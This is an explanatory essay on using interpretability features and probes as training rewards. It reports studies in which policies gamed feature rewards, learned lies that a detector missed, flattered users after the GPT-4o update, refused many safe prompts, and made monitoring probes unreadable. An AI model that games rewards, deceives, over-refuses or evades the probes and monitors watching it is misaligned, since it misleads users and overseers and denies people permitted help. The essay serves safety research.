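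Some of the faults were simple. Adding an irrelevant exchange of thanks to a factual answer raised its score, and so did telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong. Adding web addresses lowered the score. Removing the related features reduced these effects but often didn't eliminate them, so the features explained only part of the problem.

The preference model was small and already old, and better reward models probably have subtler faults. Developers could arguably find such patterns without an SAE by reading highly scored responses, but the features let them test each suspicion directly by removing the suspected feature and checking whether the score changes. However, this search started from existing responses, while the policies of Yeung and Ramaswamy did best with responses that were rare in the probe's training data.

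### When a new signal weakens the main one

Developers usually combine a feature reward with other rewards, and adding it can undo something the others achieved. The best-known example of an added signal doing this involved user ratings instead of an interpretable feature. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's view of what went wrong.

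The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

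Adding a reward based on user ratings can weaken the main reward's effect even if nobody changes the main reward. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 1.0 lower than an honest one, and the user-rating reward scores it 0.6 higher. The honest answer's advantage shrinks to 0.4. Algorithms such as GRPO can weaken the main reward's effect further, because they divide rewards by their standard deviation within a group of responses. If the two rewards are independent and vary equally, adding the second increases the standard deviation by a factor of 1.41, so the main reward has only 71 per cent of its previous effect. OpenAI has not said how it combined the rewards, and it calls its explanation an early assessment.

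OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Such trials measure ratings and preferences, among other things, so this one partly measured the same approval that the policy had trained on. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

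In a later case, the behaviour a reward encouraged also spread beyond the setting it was meant for. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training carried the habit into other modes. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and goblin mentions rose again.

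### Signs of exploitation

The most direct sign of exploitation is a widening gap between the feature score and an independent judgement of the policy's current responses. The reward alone can look stable while the policy gets worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose reward stayed near 0.50 while its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. The agent could also earn points for searching a lot, citing sources and following the format, and gains from these hid the loss in accuracy.

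A very rapid rise in the score is suspicious too. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), a policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter process reward model reached a reward of 1.0 within 100 steps, while its accuracy fell to zero. To test how much of the gain was due to style with a smaller process reward model, the researchers rephrased the policy's solutions without changing the reasoning. The rewards dropped, and the researchers estimate that style may account for nearly half of the gain. The same test would work for a feature score.

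The judge must be a separate program from the feature, and what it measures must also be independent of the feature. Sahoo and Shenk checked whether the citations in their legal responses looked plausible, and every case name they extracted after training passed, but only a search of a case database could show whether the cases exist. A judge that supplied a probe's training labels, as Gemini did in the hallucination experiment, isn't independent either.

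A developer who has independent labels for the current responses can also recalculate the feature's correlation with quality during training. In the worked model, this correlation falls from 0.58 to zero by the time value peaks, and about 100 labelled responses at each check would be enough to detect a fall that large. Sahoo and Shenk tracked a similar correlation, but theirs stayed near zero throughout, as expected for a reward unrelated to correctness.

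Random directions or features used as controls need the same scale as the real feature, and one random direction is rarely enough. For example, Yeung and Ramaswamy report that steering along their probe's direction began to affect accuracy after they had trained on it. At one steering strength, accuracy was 8 points higher with the probe's direction than with a random one, but at twice that strength it was 5 points lower. Testing several random directions would have shown whether differences this large are unusual.

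Response length is the easiest signal to monitor. In Sahoo and Shenk's run, the average response grew from 136 tokens near the start to about 250 in the second half of training, just below the 256-token limit. The number of responses that reach the limit is also useful to record, since those responses may lack an answer. A sudden drop in length can also be a warning, especially if the feature penalty adds up over tokens.

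When a feature penalises false statements, a policy can lower the penalty by making fewer claims. *Features as Rewards* ruled this out for its policy when the policy wrote without inserted corrections. The paper also compared the policy's word probabilities with the original model's, and found that they had changed 10 to 20 per cent more on unsupported claims than on supported ones. This suggests that training affected the false claims more than the true ones, although the size of the difference varied a lot between runs.

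A refusal can lower almost any penalty on bad content because it contains little for the reader to flag. Developers should therefore count how many harmless requests the policy refuses. They should also read its answers to harmful requests, because a policy can improve a harm-related score by treating those requests as harmless or by adding moralising text. Searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that" will miss some non-answers. Most of the responses from Sahoo and Shenk's legal model were long and sounded authoritative but never said yes or no.

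## How training on a feature changes what the feature measures

Padding, tidy formatting and needless refusals improve a feature score by changing the text. If the score comes from the policy's own activations, training can also change those activations, so that the same text gets a different score. A policy could then keep giving harmful answers while its harm score fell. An independent judge would find that the answers were still harmful, but not whether the score fell because of changes in the text or in the activations. To tell these apart, researchers run old, fixed text through the trained model. Any change in that text's score must come from the activations.

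### Two ways to lower the same penalty

Suppose a policy gives a harmful answer to half of all harmful requests, and a probe scores harmful answers at +2 and safe ones at −2. The average score, which training tries to lower, is 0. Training could bring it down to −1 in two ways.

| | Share of harmful answers | Score of a harmful answer | Score of a safe answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
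| Start | 50% | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| The text changes | 25% | +2 | −2 | −1 |
| The activations shift | 50% | +1 | −3 | −1 |

Only the change in the first row makes the policy safer. The two rows correspond to the two terms in the gradient of a feature penalty. An attached score includes both terms, so gradient descent follows them together, regardless of which one the developer intended. Shifting all the activations a little may also take a smaller change in the weights than answering thousands of requests differently.

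Detaching the score removes the second term, but if the probe runs on the policy, its scores can still drift because the same weights produce both the policy's words and its activations. An update that makes safe answers more likely also changes the activations for every other text, so the probe may score an old answer differently at the next update. This drift could raise scores as easily as lower them, but over hundreds of updates it can make the probe unreliable. Only a probe that runs on a fixed copy of the model is certain to give the same text the same score throughout training.

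### Training through the probe

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, used attached scores to make two models less harmful. One was Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and the other was a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. They fitted probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers. In each of 50 updates, the policy answered a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, and every token of an answer with probe score z added

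max(0, 1 + z)

to the loss. Positive scores indicate harm, so the loss reaches zero once every score is at −1 or below. They computed this loss on text the policy had already written and backpropagated it through the activations. The policy's words therefore changed only as a consequence of changes in its activations. A KL penalty, measured on ordinary instructions, protected the model's other abilities.

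With a frozen probe, the loss fell to zero, but the harm score (an automatic grade from 0 to 1, averaged over 100 harmful requests) stayed above 0.40 for both models. The activations for harmful and benign answers had shifted in the same direction, as in the last row of the table. The two groups were still easy to separate, but both now lay on the frozen probe's safe side.

Refitting the probe after every update was decisive because a shared shift in the activations then brings no lasting gain. The boundary moves with the activations, so harmful answers end up on the wrong side again. Over the run, the refitted probe turned by up to about 90 degrees from its original direction. Fitting a completely new probe after each update worked about as well.

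Fel and colleagues repeated this comparison with the same models and data. After 50 updates, the harm score was still between 0.53 and 0.62 for policies trained against a frozen probe, and between 0.05 and 0.07 for those trained with a refitted probe. But by then, the policies trained with refitted probes answered only 36 to 52 per cent of a set of safe prompts.

The policies that Libon and colleagues trained seldom learned to refuse. In the versions they selected for closer study, at most 1 per cent of responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals. The policies often answered as if the request were harmless. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the Llama policy said that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other responses seemed to comply but contained nothing usable, and many, especially from Mistral, were broken text. All of these responses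 lower the harm score, but they would not satisfy a developer who wanted the model to decline and explain why.

A possible reason is that the loss penalises activations that look harmful, whether or not the answer turns out to be harmful. In a similar response that gave a dessert recipe, a freshly fitted probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". For the same reason, the loss might have penalised a refusal that mentioned the bomb.

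The trained policies' safety didn't depend on refusing, so removing their ability to refuse did little to reduce it. Removing the directions behind refusal changed their harm score by between −0.03 and +0.07. The same treatment raised the standard Llama model's score from 0.09 to 0.76.

This method does not always produce strange answers. The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B against probes for deception and tested whether it would contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several. The answers stayed coherent, and the model often challenged the false premise in the request.

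### Rewarding the text instead

Fel and colleagues then kept the models, the data and the KL penalty but replaced the attached loss with a detached reward. They scored answers along a difference-of-means direction between harmful and safe answers, usually with a frozen copy of the starting model as the reader. The harm score from this reader was the whole reward. Each token t was charged for its own score s and, at a discount, for the scores of the tokens after it:

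G_t = s_t + γs_{t+1} + γ²s_{t+2} + …

The words that lead into a harmful passage are therefore also penalized. Values of γ that gave a horizon of about 1 to 10 tokens worked best.

For each method, the researchers selected the checkpoint with the lowest harm score among those that kept 95 per cent of the original benchmark performance and answered at least 80 per cent of a set of safe prompts. The table also shows how many prompts each policy answered from a second set of safe prompts, which the researchers did not use to select checkpoints.

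| Policy | Harm score | Safe prompts answered | Safe prompts answered, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.70 | 98% | 91% |
| Mistral, attached probe loss | 0.16 | 98% | 91% |
| Mistral, frozen reader | 0.01 | 80% | 67% |
| Llama, before training | 0.71 | 98% | 89% |
| Llama, attached probe loss | 0.19 | 90% | 86% |
| Llama, frozen reader | 0.01 | 86% | 81% |

The frozen reader nearly eliminated harmful answers, while no strength of the attached loss that met the selection rules brought the harm score below 0.15. But the policies trained with the frozen reader refused 14 to 20 per cent of the safe prompts in the first set, compared with 2 to 10 per cent for the attached loss. Fel and colleagues describe this as a few more refusals, which seems too mild for Mistral, since it failed to answer a third of the second set. When trained with DPO on preferences from a model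 that judges only text, Mistral had a higher harm score than with the frozen reader, at 0.25, but answered more of the first set, at 92 per cent.

The harm score also fell without freezing the underlying model. On Mistral, a detached reward read from the current policy, with the direction re-estimated after every update, also reached 0.01. The choice of direction mattered more. In a harder test, the researchers wrote the first words of each answer so that the policy seemed to have already agreed to help. Policies trained on the difference of means had harm scores of 0.02 to 0.04, while those trained on probes scored 0.31 to 0.44, although all the rewards were read from the same frozen copy. This agrees with the earlier steering and Waterbirds results, in which the difference of means was the better direction for changing a model. Each setting had only one run.

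The two papers discuss freezing different parts of the reader, so their advice doesn't conflict. Libon and colleagues warn against freezing the probe while the model under it keeps changing, because the activations then move away from the boundary the probe learned. Fel and colleagues freeze the model that supplies the activations, so a given text always produces the same activations and the probe never needs refitting.

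A frozen reader prevents only the second failure, and the policy can still exploit the reader by changing the text it writes. When Fel and colleagues continued training for 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, the harm score stayed at 0.01, but by the end answers to harmful requests had grown to the 256-token limit and become moralising monologues or strings of refusals, some barely grammatical. The policies answered only 40 and 58 per cent of the safe prompts. The KL penalty was active throughout, but it was measured on ordinary instructions, so it did little to restrain the answers to harmful ones. Fel and colleagues conclude that a frozen reader still needs a limit on length or on distance from the starting model. Long training with the attached loss also ended in broken text.

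### What the original probes could still read

In the Countdown experiment, the policy learned not to open the forbidden file whether the score was attached, detached or read from a frozen model. To see how training had affected the probe, Fel and colleagues ran text from the untrained model through each trained policy. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on permitted and forbidden actions and is 0.5 at chance. They did the same for harmfulness with 1,000 answers from an existing dataset, but measured AUROC.

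| | Before training | After training, attached | After training, otherwise | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmfulness, AUROC | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

With attached scores, the original probe was close to useless on Countdown after 150 updates and badly degraded on harmfulness after 50. Refitting the training probe along the way didn't protect the original one. In a further test, the researchers added an attached penalty from the original probe to a harm loss computed on a frozen copy. The original probe's AUROC on Mistral was 0.82 without the penalty and 0.67 with it, and on Llama it was 0.84 without and 0.74 with. This is good evidence that the gradient through the activations degrades the probe.

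The Countdown probe also lost 8 to 11 points when its score was detached from the gradients, so detaching did not keep its readings fixed. The reliance penalty used during DPO had a smaller effect, lowering the AUROC of the original sycophancy direction from 0.981 to 0.931.

When the old probe fails, the developer can no longer use it to check whether the policy still misbehaves. The policy may have stopped misbehaving anyway. On Countdown, the attached version suppressed cheating as well as the others did.

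If a shift in the activations lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but accuracy can fall because scores cross the probe's threshold. Moving the threshold might therefore recover some of the loss on Countdown shown in the table. It can't fix the loss on harmfulness, because the AUROC fell too. After 400 updates on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.30, which means the original probe usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones.

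The original probe has to be tested on labelled text after training, because the angle by which the concept's direction has turned doesn't show whether the probe still works. The harmfulness direction turned by up to 62 degrees on Mistral with attached scores. With the frozen reader it turned by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. In the compass example, the concept moves activations along (1, 0) and the best detector is (1, −1), so the concept raises the detector's score by 1. If training turns the concept's direction by 53 degrees, to (0.6, −0.8), the concept raises the score by 1.4 and the old detector works better than before. If the direction turns by the same angle the other way, to (0.6, 0.8), the concept lowers the score by 0.2, so the detector scores text lower when the concept is present.

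A spare probe at another layer helps little if the layers change together. The attached harm loss acted at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, because the gradient passes back through the earlier layers.

Libon and colleagues likewise found that a newly fitted probe could still detect harm. Its AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 on policies trained with refitted probes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the starting models. For deception, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. These results are reassuring, but fitting a new probe requires labelled examples, and the results in the table were measured on text that the trained policies did not write. A well-trained policy rarely produces the behaviour in question, so it is hard to collect enough examples from it to test whether the probe would catch them.

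### Five levels of monitoring

Anyone who says a concept is "still readable" after training has to specify what is reading it. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels, each allowing more of the original monitor to change.

| Level | Monitor after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer |
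| 4 | A new probe at another layer |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or the output |

If level 1 fails and level 2 succeeds, the concept has moved to another direction. If both fail and level 3 succeeds, the concept is still in the layer but in a form that no linear probe can detect. If all three fail, training has probably erased the concept from that layer, though a better nonlinear probe might still find it. Level 5 works however much the activations have changed, but it can't show what the trained model represents.

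All three outcomes appeared in Waterbirds when the researchers trained the whole image encoder instead of keeping it frozen. The background predicted every training label, so representing it still helped the encoder fit the labels. Ordinary training reached only 51.6 per cent worst-group accuracy. Reliance penalties at the last layer raised this to between 93 and 97.7 per cent, but they differed greatly in how they affected what the probes could detect.

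When the penalty acted on a fixed background direction, the encoder began to represent the background along a different direction, which the penalty did not affect. Recomputing the penalized direction every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85 to 95 per cent. With 5,000 steps between updates, the classifier came to rely on the background again each time.

A simple model shows why the concept returns so quickly. Take a two-layer linear network, null the direction that carries an unwanted input, and continue training. If the task would ideally give this input a weight of β, the first step of gradient descent restores about

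η · ‖Pw‖² · β

of that weight, where η is the step size and Pw is the part of the output weights that survives nulling. The formula doesn't depend on how thoroughly the concept was removed. Pw is large because the network needs it to read everything else, so relearning starts immediately, and it is faster when the concept is more useful for the task.

A gradient × input penalty can erase a concept from the activations. The penalty multiplies the slope of the output along the concept's direction by the activation's component along that direction, so training can lower it by reducing either one. Reducing the slope makes the classifier rely less on the concept, here the background. Reducing the component removes the background from the activations. This happened at the encoder's last layer, where the original probe and a new nonlinear probe both failed. When the penalty applied only to the slope,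 the original probe remained nearly perfect. Blocking the gradient through the component also prevents erasure, for the same reason that detaching a feature score protects the activations.

Erasing the background is fine if the only task is to classify birds, but erasing a concept such as harmfulness would be a problem, because a model has to recognise harmful requests in order to refuse them.

The third outcome, a nonlinear encoding of the background, came from using LEACE at a middle layer during training instead of a reliance penalty. LEACE edits activations so that linear probes can't read a chosen concept, in this case the background. Afterwards, the original direction had an AUROC of 0.44 and a new linear probe 0.59, but a nonlinear probe was above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could read the background again.

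A linear probe can miss information that a later layer can still use. Suppose two numbers in the activation are each +1 or −1 equally often on either background, but have the same sign when the background is water and opposite signs when it is land. Each number averages zero on both backgrounds, so a linear probe can't distinguish them. The product of the two numbers is +1 for water and −1 for land, and a later layer can compute something close to it.

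In a small simulated network, the result depended on how often the researchers recomputed the direction they removed. When they recomputed it at intervals of 20 steps or more, the concept came back in a linear form, and a linear probe explained at least 90 per cent of its variance. At intervals of 10 steps or fewer, a linear probe explained at most 1.4 per cent, but a nonlinear probe explained 99 per cent, and the network still used the concept almost as well as before.

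Refitting a probe after every update, as Libon and colleagues did, has not so far driven harmfulness into a nonlinear form. In the language models that Fel and colleagues trained for longer, a nonlinear probe had an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than a new linear one, and the gain was similar in models trained without a harm penalty. One likely reason is that nothing in those runs rewarded harmful answers, whereas in Waterbirds and the simulated network the task rewarded the unwanted concept throughout. A developer therefore most needs to test beyond level 2 when a feature penalty opposes a strong task reward.

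### Using a detector only to label data

A detector can also influence training by helping to decide which responses count as better, without supplying a reward or a gradient. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared this approach with adding a penalty on a probe's score to the training loss, using a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model that had received no alignment training. For DPO, the model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, and a probe scored their toxicity. The lowest-scoring reply became the chosen response and the highest-scoring became the rejected one. For supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate toxic comments while the loss penalized the probe's toxicity score.

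| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, probe used in training | AUROC, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, labels from a text classifier | 11% | | 0.770 |
| DPO, labels from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, attached penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.973 |

Before training, 22 to 23 per cent of replies were toxic. DPO with probe labels lowered this substantially, and the probe still worked afterwards. The attached penalty barely helped, and its three-point advantage over plain fine-tuning is well within the noise for 100 test replies. This is unsurprising, because the training text was fixed, so the model could lower the penalty only by changing its activations, not by writing something else.

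More surprisingly, toxicity was hardest for a probe to detect after DPO with a text classifier, which used no probe in training. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on probe labels preserves the features that distinguish chosen from rejected replies, but one noisy run per condition is too little evidence to tell. Ordinary training can also degrade a probe, so researchers need to compare any drop in a probe's performance with the drop in a model trained without the feature.

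Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied when this kind of labelling produces an honest policy. They simulated annotators who prefer a lie unless a detector flags it. A missed lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, so annotators preferred a missed lie to the truth about 73 per cent of the time. The detector was a linear probe on the original Llama-3.1-8B model, used only to label the data. It therefore stayed fixed during policy training and could be exploited only through the text the policy generated.

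The detector's accuracy mattered most. When it caught 95 per cent of the lies in the dataset, a policy trained with GRPO lied in 8 per cent of its responses. When it caught 57 per cent, the policy lied in 93 per cent. The policy's lying rate changed abruptly at a detection rate of roughly 70 to 75 per cent.

That threshold is surprisingly high. If a detector catches a fraction p of lies, a lie earns on average

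2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

which is more than the 1 point for the truth only if p is below one third. A policy whose lies resembled those in the dataset would have earned more by being honest even with a poor detector. The deceptive policies must have found lies that the detector missed far more often, and tests with the detector used in training confirmed this. A detection rate measured on existing text can therefore greatly overstate how well a detector will work on the text of a policy trained against it.

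With the less sensitive detector, many of the lies still scored well above truthful answers, just below the threshold used for labelling. A lower threshold would have caught these lies but also produced more false alarms.

The training algorithm also made a large difference. With DPO, fewer than 25 per cent of responses were lies at realistic detection rates. GRPO lets a policy try many responses and learn which ones score well, whereas DPO trains it on fixed pairs of responses that it did not write. Policies trained with DPO lied at a rate fairly close to the rate at which the labels favoured lies, so they seem to have learned the annotators' general preference but not which lies the detector misses. The same limitation can make DPO less effective at teaching behaviour the developer wants.

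The third condition was the KL penalty. With a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, a strong penalty brought the policy's lying close to zero, and a weak one let undetected lies rise to about 90 per cent of responses. With a detector that caught about 90 per cent, the strength of the penalty mattered much less. The penalty helped partly because the starting model was honest, and it would not make a dishonest starting model honest. It also helped because it applied to the responses the policy was being rewarded for, unlike the KL penalty in the harmfulness experiments.

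When Cundy and Gleave replaced their reward model with a more accurate one, trained to predict the exact points for each response, the policy generally lied more at the same detection rate. This was presumably because the new model was better at identifying which lies the detector missed.

Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90 per cent of lies, low-exploration algorithms such as DPO, a strong KL penalty towards a trusted model, and a separate monitor that is not used for labelling. According to Libon and colleagues, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) also found that the outcome depends on the detector, the algorithm and the regularisation. The exact thresholds probably won't hold in other settings, since Cundy and Gleave used one dataset and models of at most 8 billion parameters. A developer using another detector would have to measure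 its detection rate again on the new policy's own responses.

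## Whether to train on the features that are also used to inspect the model

Developers can use the same features to shape a model during training and, afterwards, to look for problems that don't show in its answers. Some AI safety researchers think that training on features ruins them for inspection, so developers should keep them out of training altogether. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the best-known version of this view in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). A model produces an output X by some method M, and researchers study the method with a technique T. His rule is to train only on X, never on M or T.

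### The argument for a ban

The argument has three steps:

1. A model's behaviour can mislead, so developers also need to inspect what happens inside it.
2. Training against an inspection tool removes the bad behaviour that the tool detects, but favours bad behaviour that it misses.
3. The tool therefore loses its value as a test. If it finds nothing after training, the model may be well behaved or may just have become hard to read.

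For the second step, Mowshowitz quotes a 2022 warning by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Mowshowitz's main evidence is a study of the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In that study, penalising a model for writing about cheating eventually taught it to cheat without writing about it.

Mowshowitz extends the rule to indirect uses. If a developer repairs only the tasks where a monitor flags cheating, the remaining faulty tasks reward cheating that the monitor misses, even though the monitor's score was never part of the reward. OpenAI raised this possibility in the same study but had found no evidence of it.

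The dispute turned to activations in February 2026, when Goodfire published *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by its co-founder Tom McGrath on using interpretability to steer training. Critics on the forum LessWrong replied that this was the forbidden technique. Some suspected that Goodfire planned to sell the technique to the largest AI companies.

One critic argued that activations might deserve more protection than outputs. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the written reasoning and the activations that produced it. If the developer instead trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, there is no earlier stage left to check. The same critic worried that companies would keep using any useful technique until somebody proved that it hides misbehaviour. The critic thought companies should first show that it doesn't.

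### Replies to the argument

McGrath calls his approach intentional design, by which he means choosing what a model learns from each example. He illustrates it with a text that works through some maths in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training on such texts teaches the model both maths and pirate talk. To see what an update would teach, he calculates for each SAE feature i

average over tokens of zᵢ · (dᵢ · g)

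where zᵢ is the feature's strength at a token, dᵢ its direction, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation there. A developer could then keep the maths and reject the pirate talk.

McGrath says that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the data still reward pirate talk, so the model learns another way to represent it. His principle is to avoid fighting gradient descent. He says other algorithms can make the selection, and names preventative steering among the work that inspired them. He also accepts that naive training through a probe makes the probe fail, but points out that RLFR's frozen reader kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

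In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda says he doesn't know whether using internals in training would make advanced models safer, and he wants researchers to find out before anyone rules it out. Internal features might let developers specify things that outputs can't show, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. He argues that every training target is an imperfect proxy, so a special ban on internal ones needs evidence. He also doubts that there is a reliable test yet for a ban to protect, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

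His version of McGrath's principle is more exact. If a model can do well on its task only by defeating the intervention, the intervention has to be extremely robust. But if the model can also do well with a solution the developer likes, defeating the intervention only has to be harder than adopting that solution.

Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) agrees with Mowshowitz about ordinary language models but defends a different design, based on human compassion. People feel distress when they learn that a distant friend is suffering, so some innate reward in the brain must respond to a belief. In Byrnes's simplified picture, the brain stores desires separately from beliefs, as a linear function of them, much like a reward head's score w · h. The reward changes w (the desires), while h (the beliefs) changes only to predict the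 world better. This separation, which language models lack, prevents the reward from directly teaching the brain to distort the beliefs that the reward depends on.

Byrnes added a correction on 13 February 2026, saying that the reward will still reinforce a deceptive plan that doesn't trigger the probe if the plan already exists or arises by chance. A frozen reader has the same weakness, since the policy can still learn to write text that the reader misjudges.

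Another reply in the discussion of Nanda's post was that a reward model with a linear head is already a probe on the last layer, and that years of training against such heads did no obvious harm to interpretability. But the head reads the activations of the reward model, which stays fixed while the policy trains, and nobody was relying on the head to inspect the policy. The precedent is therefore reassuring about probes on a frozen model, but it is little evidence about probes on the policy itself. Policies also regularly exploit reward models, as the argument's second step predicts.

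Others think the danger depends on how much of a concept the probe captures. *The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that a model can easily escape a linear probe by rotating the concept to a new direction or dispersing it. Escape should be harder if the tool captures structure the model needs for its reasoning, because disguising that structure would make the model less capable. Experiments by Fel and colleagues offer some support. Penalising eight directions in the chest X-ray classifier worked better than penalising one, and their harm rewards worked better along the difference of means than along probe directions.

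### How the argument compares with the experiments

The experiments on feature rewards hardly test the claim that behaviour can mislead, because they studied behaviour that anyone could see, such as opening a forbidden file. Better evidence comes from a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic says the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments is that a model may recognise tests and act differently in them. It therefore ran most of its important evaluations both normally and while suppressing features that could lead the model to believe it was being tested. Training on those features could weaken this check. Anthropic also says it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to judge the models by those states alone, so inspection is currently one source of evidence among several.

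Training sometimes favours whatever the inspection tool misses. Yeung and Ramaswamy's policy reached a near-perfect probe score while its accuracy fell, and Cundy and Gleave's deceptive policies learned to tell lies that the detector missed. But in the Countdown experiment, feature penalties nearly eliminated the cheating itself, not just the features' ability to detect it, as the record of opened files confirms.

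*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review by a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, describes a similar result on programming problems where the model had access to the function that graded it. A penalty from a probe with about 80 per cent accuracy eliminated cheating in every run, and worked better than a penalty from a perfect monitor that the researchers had deliberately degraded to 90 per cent accuracy. The researchers suggest that the probe may have picked up early signs of cheating, though they also saw signs of evasion in a minority of runs.

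Nanda's principle explains much of this variation. In Countdown, honest solutions could earn as much as cheating. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, an undetected lie earned twice as much as the truth, so honesty earned less unless the detector caught most lies. Yeung and Ramaswamy's result is harder to explain this way, because correct solutions would also have raised the probe's score. Tidy wrong solutions were apparently easier to learn. The desired behavior therefore has to be easy to find as well as able to earn the reward. The Aether review suggests that RLFR met this condition, since a model can easily learn to state what it knows and admit ignorance otherwise.

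The claim that an inspection tool loses its value when it is used in training is strongest for attached scores, which ruined the original Countdown probe even though the policy stopped cheating. Detached scores and frozen readers did much less damage, and a new linear probe usually still worked.

Nanda worries more about probes that developers retrain during training, because training against them can make the concept unreadable altogether, rather than only along one direction. Frequent probe updates had this effect in Fel and colleagues' small simulated network, where the task rewarded using the concept, but not in the harmfulness experiments, where nothing rewarded harmful answers. It therefore remains unclear whether retrained probes would have this effect when a feature-based reward opposes a strong task reward.

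Training only on outputs doesn't fully protect the tools used to inspect the model. According to the Aether review, general deception probes fell from near-perfect to roughly chance performance after reinforcement learning on a task that rewarded cheating, even though the reward didn't include a probe. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that training on outputs can also make a model's written reasoning less revealing.

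### A loss that old text does not reveal

Training can make a probe a worse test even if the probe's scores on old texts stay the same, because training changes which bad responses remain. Suppose that 1,000 of a policy's responses are bad and the probe catches 900 of them. Training then removes 95 per cent of the kind it catches and none of the kind it misses, leaving 45 of the first kind and 100 of the second. The policy is much safer, but the probe now catches only 31 per cent of its bad responses. A developer who still assumed a 90 per cent catch rate would see 45 flagged responses and estimate a total of 50 bad ones, when there are 145.

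Repeated training makes this worse. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares it to natural selection, because training for capability creates new bad behaviours, training against the tool removes the ones it detects, and the rest survive into the next round. If each round in the example added another 1,000 bad responses with the same mix, after five rounds 500 of the kind the probe misses would remain and only about 47 of the kind it catches, so the catch rate would be about 9 per cent.

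The post proposes that developers train on interpretability only at the end, with no capability training afterwards. They would run their safety evaluations on the model from before this step and trust the final model no more than that one. This avoids the repeated selection, but developers then can't cite the feature training as a reason to trust the model more.

Most of the language-model experiments covered a single round of between 50 and 400 updates, and the reinforcement-learning and probe-training runs used models with at most 14 billion parameters. They don't show what happens when a developer uses many features over successive generations of a model. They also didn't test a policy that knew about the probe and had a reason to defeat it, the case that most worries supporters of a ban. The results could be too optimistic for such a model, and short experiments on weaker models can't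 show by how much.

### Keeping some tools out of training

One compromise is to train with some tools and reserve others for testing. In the Aether review's version of this rule, which comes from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, any measure can be used in training as long as others, uncorrelated with it, remain available for validation.

McGrath suggests training with tools that take little compute, such as SAEs, because training runs them constantly. Testing happens less often, so it could use slower tools, such as agents that investigate a model for a long time or activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He describes this division as hypothetical and says it would need extensive testing before anyone used it on a frontier model.

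The compromise works better when the tools miss different bad responses. Suppose a reserved probe also caught 900 of the original 1,000 bad responses. Its performance after training depends on how many of the training probe's 100 misses it catches.

| Training probe's misses that the reserved probe catches | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 90% |
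| 50 of 100 | 90% | 64% |
| None | 90% | 31% |

Before training, the three reserved probes look equally good. To distinguish them, a developer has to collect bad responses that the training probe misses and run each reserved probe on those. This takes a lot of labelled data, because the training probe misses only 100 of 1,000 bad responses.

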